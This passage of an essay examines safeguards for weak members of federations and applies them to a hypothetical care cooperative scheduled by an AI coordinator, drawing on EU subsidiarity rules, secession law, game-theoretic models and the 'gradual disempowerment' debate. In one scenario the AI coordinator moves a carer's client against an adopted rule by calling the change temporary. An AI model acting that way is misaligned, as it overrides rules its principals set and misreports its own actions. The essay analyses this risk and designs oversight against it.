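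The European Parliament found little evidence that reasoned opinions lead the Commission to change its proposals significantly. A conference of national parliaments' European affairs committees recommended lowering the yellow-card threshold to a quarter of the votes and extending the deadline to ten weeks. The Commission opposed the lower threshold and said it would require changing the treaties, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

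A parliament can also challenge an adopted law in court. In 2024, the French National Assembly became the first chamber to do so, over an EU regulation on asylum and migration. The case was still open when the European Commission reported in September 2025.

### Who appoints the umpire?

When a state and the centre disagree about who may decide, a constitutional or supreme court interprets the rules in most federations. If the centre appoints the judges, it can choose people with a generous view of central power. It may also control the court's budget and the range of cases it can hear. American states take part in appointing Supreme Court justices only through their senators, and in Canada the choice effectively belongs to the federal prime minister. In Germany, the lower house elects half of the constitutional court's judges and the Bundesrat elects the other half.

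The economist Roland Vaubel suspected that judges might favour central government even if it had no power over them. *Constitutional safeguards against centralization in federal states* (Vaubel, 1996) compared the central government's share of public spending in about 50 countries in 1989–91, and found that it was lower in federal states and in rich or large countries. Vaubel's later work, on up to 42 countries, also considered the position of the highest court. The central share was significantly higher where judges were independent of the federal government and parliament, and where the constitution was hard to amend.

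Vaubel suggests two reasons why judges on a central court may favour centralization. More central law gives them more matters to decide, and people who already favour the centre may be keener to work there. A constitution that is hard to amend makes the judges' rulings hard to reverse.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. It compares different countries instead of following the same ones before and after a reform, and only some of them are federations. At least one result loses conventional statistical significance without Switzerland. Cause and effect might also run the other way, if strongly united countries find it easier to tolerate independent judges. Spending is a poor measure of who decides, because a state can spend heavily on carrying out laws that the centre wrote. Dardanelli and colleagues found that changes in judges' views could push a federation in either direction, which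 fits poorly with a constant bias towards the centre. Still, Vaubel identifies an easily missed danger, which is that an umpire free of pressure from the centre can still gain when the centre grows.

For the EU, Vaubel recommends requiring judges to have judicial experience, ideally on the highest national courts, and adding a separate court for subsidiarity. A court that heard only subsidiarity cases would at least not add to its own caseload by allowing the EU to act.

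### The case for leaving it to politics

Some American legal scholars think courts should leave most of these disputes to politics. *Federalism, Judicial Independence, and the Power of Precedent* (Bednar, 2001) sets out their reasoning and rejects it. Herbert Wechsler argued in 1954 that Congress protects the states because they strongly influence who sits in it. Jesse Choper added that an unelected court has limited authority and should save it for individual rights. Larry Kramer put more weight on political parties, which tie national politicians to state ones. In 1985 a narrow majority of the Supreme Court adopted much of this view when it let federal wage law apply to a Texas city's transport workers.

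Bednar's main reply is that politicians have an incentive to overstep, because they win votes by providing what their constituents want, even if the matter belongs to another level of government. Voters could punish them for overstepping, but few people know which level is responsible for what. Parties adopt whatever position helps them win, so they protect the balance only by luck. State governments can't always be relied on either, since they sometimes file court briefs supporting federal encroachment.

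Bednar concedes that courts also have a weakness. Judges can restrain a central government most easily when its branches are divided, so they are least able to protect the states when one party controls every branch, which is when the states need protection most. Precedent may help, because a court that follows its own earlier rulings can credibly threaten to strike down a law. The public respects consistency, and a government that retaliates will look as if it is attacking settled law. Bednar argues this from theory and from a run of American cases in the 1990s, so it is more a plausible account of one court than a tested rule.

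Court action and political action also overlap. Francis argues in *Litigation as a Political Safeguard of Federalism* that a lawsuit can protect states before any judge rules, because it forces the state and federal governments to oppose each other in public and to say which of them is responsible for what. Even if the state loses, the case may expose a quiet transfer of power. Both routes depend on people whose job is to object on the state's behalf, such as premiers, party leaders and government lawyers. A carer in a cooperative has nobody to do this for them, except perhaps an AI assistant.

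### When AI drafts the group's statement

Whoever drafts a proposal influences the vote, because members usually compare the draft with the existing rule and not with all the alternatives. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, describes the Habermas Machine, an AI drafter that Google DeepMind researchers tested in 2024. People in small groups each wrote an opinion on a public policy question. The AI drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each person would rank them, and used a simulated election to pick the best. The members criticized the winning draft, then judged the AI's revision.

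Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The successful statements kept the majority's position but included dissenting views. This was mediation, since people wrote the opinions and criticisms themselves and made the final choice. But the statement they chose was not binding. A minority that accepts a statement because it includes their objection may not accept a work schedule that does nothing to address it.

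Larger groups are harder to summarize fairly. The DeliberationBank project (2025) collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions and had 4,500 people judge AI-written summaries. It trained an automatic evaluator on these judgments and used it to test 18 language models, which persistently under-represented minority positions. One dissenter in a group of five supplies a fifth of the material, but Ines's objection in a cooperative of 300 is one line among hundreds, and a summary can be accurate about most members without mentioning it.

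### When AI votes for a member

A delegate has to predict what a person would want, and estimates of how well AI does this vary widely. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed each participant for two hours and gave the transcript to a language model. The model predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with AI copies of them in 19 studies. The correlation between a person's answers and the copy's averaged only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the copies perfectly captured how people differ.

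The questions probably explain part of the difference. Answers to a general survey are fairly predictable from a long interview, while the 19 studies covered many narrower and less familiar choices. Proposals in a cooperative are often narrow and unfamiliar too. The copies also did better for people who were well educated, well off or politically moderate. If delegates have the same pattern of errors, they will be worst at representing people with unusual views, who most need the protection of a vote. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in these studies and may predict better, but they still have no access to a preference that the member has never expressed.

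*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett and colleagues, 2025) defines good representation by its outcome. A digital representative succeeds if the group reaches the same decision as it would have with the person taking part. The paper shows that a language model can be trained for this role in groups looking for a consensus. The definition is sensible for a designer who cares about the group's decision, but a delegate can meet it very easily if its member is rarely decisive. Luxembourg's vote could not change the result on Commission proposals in 1958, so a machine voting at random for Luxembourg would have passed the test every time.

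A delegate might also act on what would be good for a member rather than on what the member says. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) compared the two approaches in simulated votes on American policy. Models that gave more weight to people's long-term interests came closer to expert opinion where experts broadly agreed, but leaned more towards their own default positions where experts did not. Ines's assistant faced a question of the second kind, because no expert can say whether forty minutes of driving matters more than a client of four years. An assistant that tries to work out her deeper interests may therefore end up following its own default position.

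Delegation still has advantages. In the bargaining experiments of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants liked an AI adviser best but did better on average when a delegate bargained for them. Without delegation, some members of the cooperative would never vote. But if many assistants share a model, the same wording in a proposal could mislead them at once, and 300 votes would then represent far fewer independent judgments. It would be reasonable to let assistants vote on routine matters but count only votes that members cast themselves when a proposal affects a protected decision.

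### A veto among 300 members

One member's vote has little power in a group of this size. If a rule needs 151 votes and every combination of the other 299 votes is equally likely, as the Banzhaf index assumes, Ines's vote decides the outcome about 4.6% of the time. If each of the others instead has a 60% chance of voting yes, independently, the chance falls to about one in 8,000. Her own vote will almost never save her client, but she can still influence the outcome by persuading colleagues.

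Giving each member a veto over the whole rule would solve this, but it would also make rules hard to pass, as Poland's parliament found. If each of the 300 members independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The cooperative would pass about one proposal in twenty, and any member who wanted a favour could threaten to block even those.

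Canada's constitution has a more workable model. Some amendments that take powers from the provinces can pass with the consent of the federal parliament and seven provinces that have at least half the population, but they do not apply in a province that formally objects. If Ines had this kind of veto, the coordinator could introduce its new rule for everyone else but would have to plan around her. This works for client pairings, because one carer can keep the old arrangement while others change, but it would not work for a rule on sharing weekend shifts, because each person who opts out leaves more Sundays for everybody else.

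For such shared burdens, the cooperative could require a double majority, so that a rule would need the support of most members and most of those directly affected. The coordinator's proposal would fail if it won the overall vote by 220 to 80 but 45 of the 60 carers with long-standing clients voted against it. The members would have to define "directly affected" in advance, since a coordinator that drew up the list for each vote could decide the result by choosing who was on it.

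A version of the EU's yellow card would be weaker but easier to run. If a third of the members objected within a set time, the coordinator's proposal would go back to the elected board, which would have to justify it in writing. Assistants could make this work better than it does in the EU, because they can read every proposal on the day it appears and tell members which ones affect them. The board would need to answer to the objectors for its reply, or it might treat objections much as the Commission treats reasoned opinions.

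### Who would judge the coordinator?

Suppose the cooperative adopts the rule protecting long-standing pairings, and the coordinator moves Ines's client anyway because it classifies the change as temporary. The coordinator should not be the one to decide whether the move broke the rule. If a second AI from the same supplier decided instead, it would resemble a court that the centre appoints, and the supplier would have a commercial interest in a coordinator with a wide remit.

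The panel's members could judge a system that plans better than they do, because they would not have to find a better schedule. They would have to decide whether a change with no end date is temporary, which is an ordinary question about the meaning of a rule. Where facts are in dispute, such as the forty minutes of driving, the panel could have an independent planner recalculate the route from the same records, so it would need a right to see them.

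AI could also do some of the judging. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing each decision. The same arrangement might suit small scheduling complaints, if the cooperative chose the AI arbitrator separately from the coordinator and a carer could insist on a full human hearing.

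Germany's way of choosing judges suggests how to form a panel. The carers could elect two members, the board could appoint two, and the four could choose a chair from another cooperative. Given Vaubel's warning, the chair's fees should not rise with the number of matters the coordinator controls. The panel should also publish its reasons and normally follow its earlier rulings. A carer could then tell whether a complaint was likely to succeed, and the supplier would find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome ruling as one panel's opinion.

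A hearing would help even a carer who lost. The supplier would have to explain in front of the members why the software had treated a permanent change as temporary, and other carers might realise that the same thing had happened with their own clients. If the panel ruled for Ines, the board would need the technical means to restore the old schedule itself. Otherwise, another carer could stay on Monday's list despite the ruling.

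## The power to refuse and to resist together

A constitutional court has no army. When it rules against a central government, the politicians who lost still control the police, the treasury and usually the soldiers, so they could ignore the ruling. Most of the time they obey, partly out of respect for the law. But politicians with little respect for the law often obey too, because they know that states, officials and voters might stop cooperating with a government that broke the rules, and that this could leave them worse off than obeying would.

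Ines's cooperative could sue a supplier that ignored the panel. But a lawsuit might take two years, and by then her client would be used to somebody else. The carers have to rely on what they can withhold themselves to deal with everyday breaches.

### A bargain that enforces itself

In 2005, de Figueiredo and the political scientist Barry Weingast published a model of self-enforcing federalism that shows when the threat of withdrawn cooperation is enough. It compares the benefits of union with the centre's power to punish and what a state would lose by leaving. Their 1997 draft has a version simple enough to work through with numbers.

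Every year each state pays the centre a dollar, holds the dollar back or leaves the union. The centre spends part of each dollar, x, on services for the states, such as defence, and keeps the rest. The services are worth θ times what they cost, because the centre can do things that no state could do alone. The symbol δ, a number between 0 and 1, stands for how much the centre values a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. The union can last under these conditions:

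| Condition | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| The chance of catching a state that holds back its dollar, times the fine, is at least 1 | States save money by not paying |
| x is at least 1/θ | States get back less than they pay, so they leave |
| x is at most δ | The centre gains by keeping everything once and letting the union collapse |

In the last row, x can be no more than δ because, above that, the centre would earn more by breaking its word. A centre that keeps its word earns 1 − x from each state every year, which is worth (1 − x)/(1 − δ) in total. A centre that keeps the whole dollar earns 1 from each state only once, because the states then leave.

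Suppose the centre's services are worth three times their cost, like the shared army described earlier, and δ is 0.9. The centre then has to spend between 33 and 90 cents of each dollar on the states. The states would like the whole dollar back, but the centre has to keep some of it so that it has something to lose by cheating them.

Every split between 33 and 90 cents can last, including one in which the centre keeps two thirds of the money. The split the states get depends on what they will resist together. A state that leaves in protest while the others stay may achieve nothing, so each state has reason to wait unless it expects the rest to act. In the model, a constitution solves this problem. The states agree beforehand on the point at which they will all stop cooperating, and they set it at 90 cents. The constitution lets each state know what the others will count as a breach, though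 it doesn't make any state stronger.

The agreement also has to protect each state individually. In the draft's simplest stable union, all the states stop paying if the centre fines even one that has paid its share. If each state objected only to its own fines, the centre could unfairly fine them one at a time.

States get worse terms when leaving is costly. Suppose a departing state would have to give up the equivalent of four years' payments, and the centre would collect them, as it might if the state paid to avoid an invasion. By the draft's formulas, the states would then stay for as little as 20 cents on the dollar, and the most they could hold the centre to would fall from 90 cents to 54. The centre can also vary the terms by state, giving the least to those that would find it hardest to leave.

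The founders of a union therefore face a trade-off. A stronger centre gets more value from each dollar, but it can punish a departing state more severely. The founders should stop adding to its power when they would lose more in bargaining strength than they would gain in services. A centre that writes the rules itself will go further, and take as much power as the state that would lose the most by leaving will accept. Platform companies that draft their own terms of service are in a similar position.

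The model shows how such a bargain can hold, but it assumes that every state can see what the centre has done. In practice, states can often disagree about whether the centre has broken the bargain.

### Early America and Russia

Under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that united the American states before 1789, Congress could ask the states for money but had no practical way to make them pay. In 1786 it asked for $3.8 million and received $663. The new constitution let the federal government tax people directly, which solved the problem of unpaid contributions but made the states worry that the federal government would have too much power.

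The cases in the 1997 draft include the nullification crisis, in which one state tried to decide alone what counted as a breach. In November 1832 South Carolina declared two federal tariffs void within its borders. Its leaders thought it obvious that Congress had no right to protect northern factories at the expense of southern planters. No other state joined it. President Andrew Jackson threatened to use force and Congress authorised it, but Congress also agreed to lower the tariffs over the following decade, and South Carolina backed down. The state won cheaper imports but did not persuade the others that a state could cancel a federal law.

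In the early 1990s, many Russian regions held back taxes from Moscow, much as the American states had done under the Articles of Confederation. De Figueiredo and colleagues see strong parallels between the two cases. Moscow responded with more than forty treaties, each with its own terms. Tatarstan's leaders could defend their own treaty, but the regions shared no terms whose violation would have alarmed them all, and they put up little joint resistance when Moscow took back control after 2000.

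de Figueiredo and colleagues also suggest that a centre that becomes too strong takes more and more for itself, until its regions gain nothing from keeping the bargain. Russia's regions have stayed anyway. The model can explain this too, because two wars in Chechnya had shown the others what leaving might cost.

A centre can also use money to keep its units from acting together. Weingast (2007), in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, describes governments that pay for water, roads and schools only in places that vote for them. Voters who dislike such a government may still support it, because if only their town votes against it, the town loses its road repairs and the government stays in power. Weingast calls this "tragic brilliance" and argues that local governments with their own revenue are better protected against it.

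### When states refuse to help

American states can no longer threaten to secede, but they still have some lesser leverage. The federal government relies on state and local officials for much of its work, and the Supreme Court has ruled that it cannot order them to do that work.

In 1993 Congress required local police chiefs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs sued, and in *Printz v. United States* (1997) the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018), the Court applied the same rule to a law that barred states from authorising sports betting, holding that Congress has no power to issue direct orders to state governments. Seven of the nine justices supported the central holding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets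 Against Commandeering* (2018).

This rule against "commandeering" leaves federal power largely intact. Congress can still regulate gun buyers or betting companies directly, but it has to use and pay its own staff and take the blame if the policy fails. The rule also protects refusals regardless of their politics. In the 1990s it helped sheriffs who opposed gun control, and *The Political Stakes of Commandeering in Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) notes that cities used it to avoid helping with deportations during Donald Trump's first presidency.

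Congress can get around the rule by attaching conditions to federal money, so the Court has limited those conditions too. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including funds for people it already covered. Federal Medicaid money made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found this threat coercive, and Chief Justice John Roberts compared it to "a gun to the head". In 1987, by contrast, the Court had let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that set the drinking age below 21. After the 2012 ruling, states could turn down the expansion and keep their existing funds. Ten still had not expanded Medicaid in 2025.

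A dispute in Illinois shows both the strength and the limits of refusal. State and local laws there largely bar the police from helping with civil immigration enforcement, including by holding people for federal agents without a judge's warrant. In February 2025 the Justice Department sued Illinois, Chicago and Cook County to overturn these laws. A federal judge dismissed the case that July, ruling that the Constitution protects a state's decision not to take part. In September another federal judge ruled that the federal government could not require a group of states to help with immigration enforcement in order to receive disaster funds.

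Illinois won the right not to help, but it could not keep federal agents out. That same September, the federal government began a large immigration operation in and around Chicago with its own officers. The government had only about 6,000 deportation officers at the start of 2025, compared with more than 700,000 state and local police officers nationwide, so a big city's refusal to help made its work slower and more expensive. But in July 2025 Congress gave the immigration agency about $75 billion, partly to hire 10,000 more officers. A centre with enough money can replace at least some of the help its units withhold.

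### If institutions need people less

AI could make such replacements much cheaper, and not only for police work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people both because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to function. The paper suggests that this need may be even more important than elections, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

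Economies and governments depend on people's work, taxes, and cooperation. Workers have received about 60% of American national output for over a century, and most governments rely largely on taxes from their citizens. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

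AI could weaken all of these. If most tax revenue comes from AI companies, a government loses less by neglecting everyone else. If machines do most of the surveillance and policing, fewer people are in a position to refuse an order. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because companies and governments hand over work when rivals that do so pull ahead, and each handover may make sense by itself. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that strikes also lose much of their force if output barely falls when people stop working. It grants that an army of autonomous weapons would still need people for supplies and maintenance.

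Oil states offer a partial precedent. Their rulers need little tax from citizens and can use oil money to keep powerful groups loyal. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the tokens, or small units of text, that AI models process. It warns that governments living on AI revenue could become similarly independent of their citizens, and argues for introducing the tax before they lose their reason to care. Its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated. Some oil states treat their citizens generously while giving them little say. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. The precedent suggests that a government's independence from its citizens is dangerous mainly where institutions were weak before the oil money arrived, although Norway still needs its citizens' work and collects plenty of tax from them.

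Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a remedy in one area can worsen problems in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people who had lost their jobs could live decently. But the government would gain leverage over them because they depended on it for their living, and they would lose the leverage they had when it depended on their work.

### The dispute over who would lose power

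The most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but denies that humanity as a whole would lose control. By default, humans would own the machines. They could have capable AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. The heads of a few governments and AI companies would also foresee the danger, could ask truthful AI for advice, and are few enough to reach an agreement. On this view, gradual change would probably leave power with a small elite. The essay guesses that a world where AI does what its developers want and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals.

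This criticism may well be right about humanity as a whole, but a carer, a driver or a province that has lost all leverage is no better off because a few company directors still have some. The criticism even strengthens the case for protecting ordinary members, since it implies that most of them will lose influence without anyone deliberately seizing it.

Ownership may also protect people less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but they would not have that option in an economy without wages.

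*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people could wait and deal with the problem as it emerges, with better AI to help them. An earlier essay by Kulveit, *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, warns that people tend to assume some other system will step in. Economists, for instance, expect the state to redistribute, while the state's reasons to serve people are getting weaker. Waiting is also risky because the evidence that people are losing leverage improves as they lose it, so by the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people may have little leverage left.

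Another criticism is that handing over decisions may not be bad at all. People are often selfish, biased and badly informed, and a well-designed AI might govern better. That could be true of many decisions, but it would be safer to hand them over while people could still take them back.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that these scenarios leave out conflict. In Jedlička's reading, every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back. Jedlička borrows an image from the history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. The expectation of powerful AI might cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

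A good deal of historical evidence supports this objection, and it makes a smooth decline less likely. But people need leverage to resist. Jedlička's argument is most convincing for the years in which employers and governments still depend on human work, which is also when resistance would achieve most.

### A simplified calculation

A small calculation shows how replacement could turn a safe bargain into an unsafe one. It is a deliberate simplification, with invented numbers. Suppose a centre can gain G, once, by breaking its agreement with its members. They respond by withdrawing cooperation for good, which costs the centre P in every later period. With δ as before, those losses add up to δP + δ²P + δ³P and so on, which equals δ/(1 − δ) times P. The centre therefore keeps the bargain if:

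G ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × P

If δ is 0.9, then δ/(1 − δ) is 9. With G = 5 and P = 1, the centre would lose 9 in order to gain 5, so it keeps its word. Now suppose AI can do part of what the members refuse to do:

| Share of the withdrawn cooperation that AI replaces | Total loss to the centre | Is a gain of 5 worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | No |
| 25% | 6.75 | No |
| 44.4% | 5 | The two are equal |
| 50% | 4.5 | Yes |

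Breaking the agreement becomes worthwhile for the centre once AI replaces about 44% of people. Members may see no warning before then, because the centre behaves equally well at 10% and at 40%. Its good conduct is therefore little evidence of how safe they are.

Poor coordination reduces the loss from a refusal, just as replacement does, and the two effects multiply. If only 60% of the members would join a refusal, the total loss falls from 9 to 5.4 even without any replacement by AI. The members could then no longer hold the centre to the bargain if AI could do just 8% of what they withheld. A centre that cares less about the future is also harder to restrain. With δ at 0.8, the total loss is only 4, and the members could not hold the centre to the bargain even if all of them refused.

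The calculation assumes that replacing half of the work removes half of the loss. In practice, some tasks stop all the others when nobody does them. If software can plan every visit but cannot help a client out of bed, the carers can still halt a care service, and they will keep that leverage until a machine can do the lifting. Drivers for a ride-hailing company are in a weaker position, because each driverless car it runs makes a strike easier for the company to withstand. The calculation also leaves out what refusal costs the members, who may run out of savings before the centre gives in.

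### Could AI help members resist together?

Members who want to resist a breach have to notice it, agree that it is one, and believe that enough others will act. AI could help with all of this. Kulveit and colleagues recommend research on AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and on tools for collective bargaining.

Noticing is the easiest part to improve. A single Uber driver could not tell how the company's cut had changed, but the pattern became clear once 258 drivers pooled their records. Assistants could make such comparisons every week. They could also check whether a coordinator was giving the worst shifts to the carers least able to leave, as the model suggests a centre would if it knew each member's circumstances.

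Getting members to act is harder, because each one fears being alone. Conditional promises can help. Several American states have agreed to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with 270 of the 538 electoral votes have joined. Until then, no state gives anything up. An assistant could hold a similar promise for a carer, such as "I will refuse if at least 150 others do", and reveal it only when enough carers have made the same one.

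The same technology can help the centre. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it could put pressure on the government. A coordinator who saw a list of conditional promises would know exactly whom to win over with better shifts. In the cooperative, the company that supplies all 300 assistants has an interest in the outcome, so the carers should keep such a list somewhere else. An assistant that reported every late schedule as a breach would do harm too, because members would soon stop reading its warnings.

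The best trigger for the carers would be one that needs no interpretation. They could agree that it is met if the coordinator has not carried out a panel ruling within seven days, whichever carer the ruling concerns. Ines's colleagues would then respond to her case as they would to their own, without having to decide how they felt about her forty minutes of driving.

They would also have to choose what to withhold. Refusing visits would hurt the clients first, so most carers would rightly not do it. But they could withhold other things the coordinator needs, such as their location data and their acceptance of swapped shifts. The cooperative could also pay the supplier's monthly fee into a separate account until the supplier complied. The cooperative could follow the American rules and guarantee that a carer who turns down a new arrangement loses only the benefits of that arrangement and none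 of their existing shifts.

Losing one cooperative's fee may not worry the supplier much. If the supplier served fifty others of the same size, that fee would be less than 2% of its income from all of them. The supplier might accept that loss to avoid rebuilding its software around a panel's rulings, but not the loss of all 51 fees. The cooperatives could therefore agree to withhold payment together whenever the supplier defied any of their panels. The supplier might switch off the coordinator in response, so each cooperative would need a recent schedule that its own members could open and a few people who still knew how to change it.

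## Exit and the limits of the threat to leave

A cooperative that keeps its own copy of the schedule, and has people who can change it, could also leave its supplier for good. Ines could leave the cooperative, too, by joining another or visiting clients on her own. Exit means leaving a collective, or moving to another, without losing more than the member can bear. It is an attractive safeguard for one member among 300 because one person can do it without winning a vote or a court case.

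Founders of federations have long worried about the drawback of letting members leave. When members can leave easily, the centre has to treat them well, but any member can demand favours in return for staying, which is known as a hold-up. Making it hard to leave prevents hold-ups but lets the centre treat members badly.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1991 that a constitution should not include a right to secede, because such a right would raise the stakes of everyday decisions, discourage compromise, and invite blackmail. Most constitution writers seem to have agreed. By one count, only the constitutions of Croatia, Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, and Saint Kitts and Nevis explicitly allow secession.

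### When a right to leave makes a union possible

Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025) point out in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession* that a weak state may refuse to join a union it cannot leave. In their model, one of two states is in charge each year and proposes how to divide what the union produces. The other can accept, or refuse and cause a deadlock that harms both. If the constitution allows secession, the other can also leave.

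An invented example shows the difference this makes. Two states would each produce 1 a year alone, but together they produce 3. Each loses 0.4 from a deadlock and 0.1 from a departure. The larger state is in charge nine years out of ten, and both value a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff now.

Without a right to leave, the larger state offers only 0.6, which is what the smaller one would get from a deadlock. The smaller state gets 0.6 in nine years and 2.4 in the year it is in charge, an average of 0.78. It would get 1 by itself, so it never joins. With a right to leave, the larger state must offer about 0.85 in the model. The smaller state's average rises to just over 1, so it joins, and the larger state still gets almost 2. If a departure caused a loss of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the smaller state's average would fall just below 1 and it would stay out.

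The right to leave makes no difference when power is more evenly balanced. If the larger state were in charge less than about 76% of the time, the smaller one would lose too much by leaving for its threat to be credible.

This answers only part of Sunstein's objection. In the model, the state in charge makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the smaller state never gets more than the minimum that makes staying worthwhile. Real members can ask for more, as Britain did before its 2016 referendum, when it used the prospect of leaving the European Union to win concessions from the other members, including limits on welfare payments to newly arrived EU workers. The concessions lapsed when British voters chose to leave.

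A constitution can also allow exit but make it difficult. Nevis may leave its federation with Saint Kitts if two thirds of its voters agree. In 1998 about 62% voted to leave, so Nevis stayed because the vote fell short of two thirds.

### Article 50 and the Quebec ruling

The European Union and Canada have both tried to make leaving orderly, but they give the departing member very different powers. The EU's rules are in Article 50 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*. Canada's come from an opinion by the Supreme Court of Canada (1998), issued after the federal government asked whether Quebec could secede unilaterally.

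| | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Who can decide to leave? | Any member state, under its own constitution | No province alone |
| What must the others do? | Negotiate a withdrawal agreement | Negotiate, if a clear majority votes to leave on a clear question |
| What if the talks fail? | Membership ends after two years, unless every state agrees to an extension | The province has no legal right to leave by itself |

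Under Article 50, the other EU members cannot stop a state from leaving. A single member cannot block the withdrawal agreement either, because the Council approves it by qualified majority, with the European Parliament's consent. But the two-year limit puts pressure on the departing state, which usually has more to lose from leaving without an agreement and needs every other government's consent to extend the deadline. It also takes no part in the other members' discussions about its departure. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after three extensions. To return, it would have to apply like any new member.

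A member state that has given notice to leave the European Union can cancel that notice at any time before it leaves. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The United Kingdom is free to revoke unilaterally the notification* (2018) explains that the state does not need the other members' permission and remains on unchanged terms. According to Statewatch's *Brexit*, the decision to cancel must follow a democratic process, and the written notice of that decision must be unequivocal and unconditional. These rules limit a state's ability to use the threat of leaving as leverage, since cancelling gives it no right to better terms than before.

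The Canadian court started from the ties the provinces had built up since 1867. A vote in Quebec would affect people throughout the country, so a Quebec majority could not dictate the terms of separation. But the rest of Canada could not ignore a clear vote to leave either. The court said the talks that followed would be between two legitimate majorities and would have to cover the rights of minorities inside and outside Quebec.

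The Supreme Court of Canada left politicians to decide what counts as a clear majority or a clear question. In 2000 the federal parliament gave the House of Commons the power to judge both, and Quebec's legislature replied with a law under which half the votes plus one is enough. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether any duty to negotiate had arisen. The court added that an illegal secession might still succeed if other countries recognised Quebec, and that those countries would probably consider how both sides had behaved. That gives each side a reason to negotiate in good faith, even though no judge would supervise the talks.

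Article 50 is the better model for a person, because nobody should need their colleagues' permission to quit. The Canadian duty to negotiate is useful for dealing with what a person leaves behind. If Ines quits, somebody has to settle who will visit her other clients and whether those clients may follow her.

Quebec's provincial election in October 2026 showed that a threat to leave can be weak even when there is a legal way out. The Parti Québécois won after promising a referendum on independence, but it fell short of a majority. Support for independence was only about 30%, according to the Associated Press' *Quebec separatists vowing independence vote win an election but fall short* (2026). The promise may have hurt the party. Global News' *Poll suggests PQ referendum pledge cost party majority* (2026) reports a poll suggesting that it could have won a majority without the pledge.

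Two weeks later, Albertans voted on whether to pursue a binding referendum on leaving Canada. About 75% chose to stay, according to preliminary results in BNN Bloomberg's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026). Euronews' *Alberta’s “no” to separation hands PM Mark Carney a unity win* (2026) says that Donald Trump's trade war and annexation threats had pushed Canadians closer together. Independence is less attractive for a small country when its much larger neighbour is hostile, and the leader of the Parti Québécois has promised not to hold a referendum while Trump is in office. The strength of a threat to leave depends on conditions outside the union, which neither the member nor the centre may control.

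### The largest group that exit can discipline

A member who is free to leave still cannot deter a group's centre from exploiting them if the centre would lose little by their departure. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models this problem. People can act alone or join a group to share a fixed cost. One member of each group, the centre, makes decisions for the rest and can treat any of them fairly or exploit them for its own gain. The model runs in rounds, and members can leave only at the end of a fixed period.

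| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of people in the group, including the centre | Varies |
| κ | Cost per round, which the whole group shares equally | 1 |
| ℓ | What an ordinary member loses per round by giving up control | 0.6 |
| d | What the centre takes per round from a member it exploits | 0.4 |
| δ | Chance that the interaction continues after each round | 0.99 |
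| L | Number of rounds before members can leave | 5 |
| α | Chance that an exploited member notices and leaves | 1 |

A person who acts alone pays κ. An ordinary member pays a share of the cost, κ/m, and also loses ℓ. Joining a group that treats its members fairly is therefore worthwhile if:

κ/m + ℓ ≤ κ, or m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ)

In the example, κ/(κ − ℓ) is 1/0.4, or 2.5, so the smallest group worth joining has three people.

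The upper limit comes from the centre's choice. If it exploits one member, it gains d in each of the L rounds before that member can leave. Allowing for the chance that everything stops earlier, this is worth:

d × (1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ)

If the member then leaves and nobody takes their place, one person fewer shares the cost. The centre's own share rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)) in every later round. The expected loss is:

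α × δᴸ/(1 − δ) × κ/(m(m − 1))

The centre has no reason to exploit anyone as long as this loss is at least as large as the gain. Rearranging gives:

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / (d(1 − δᴸ))

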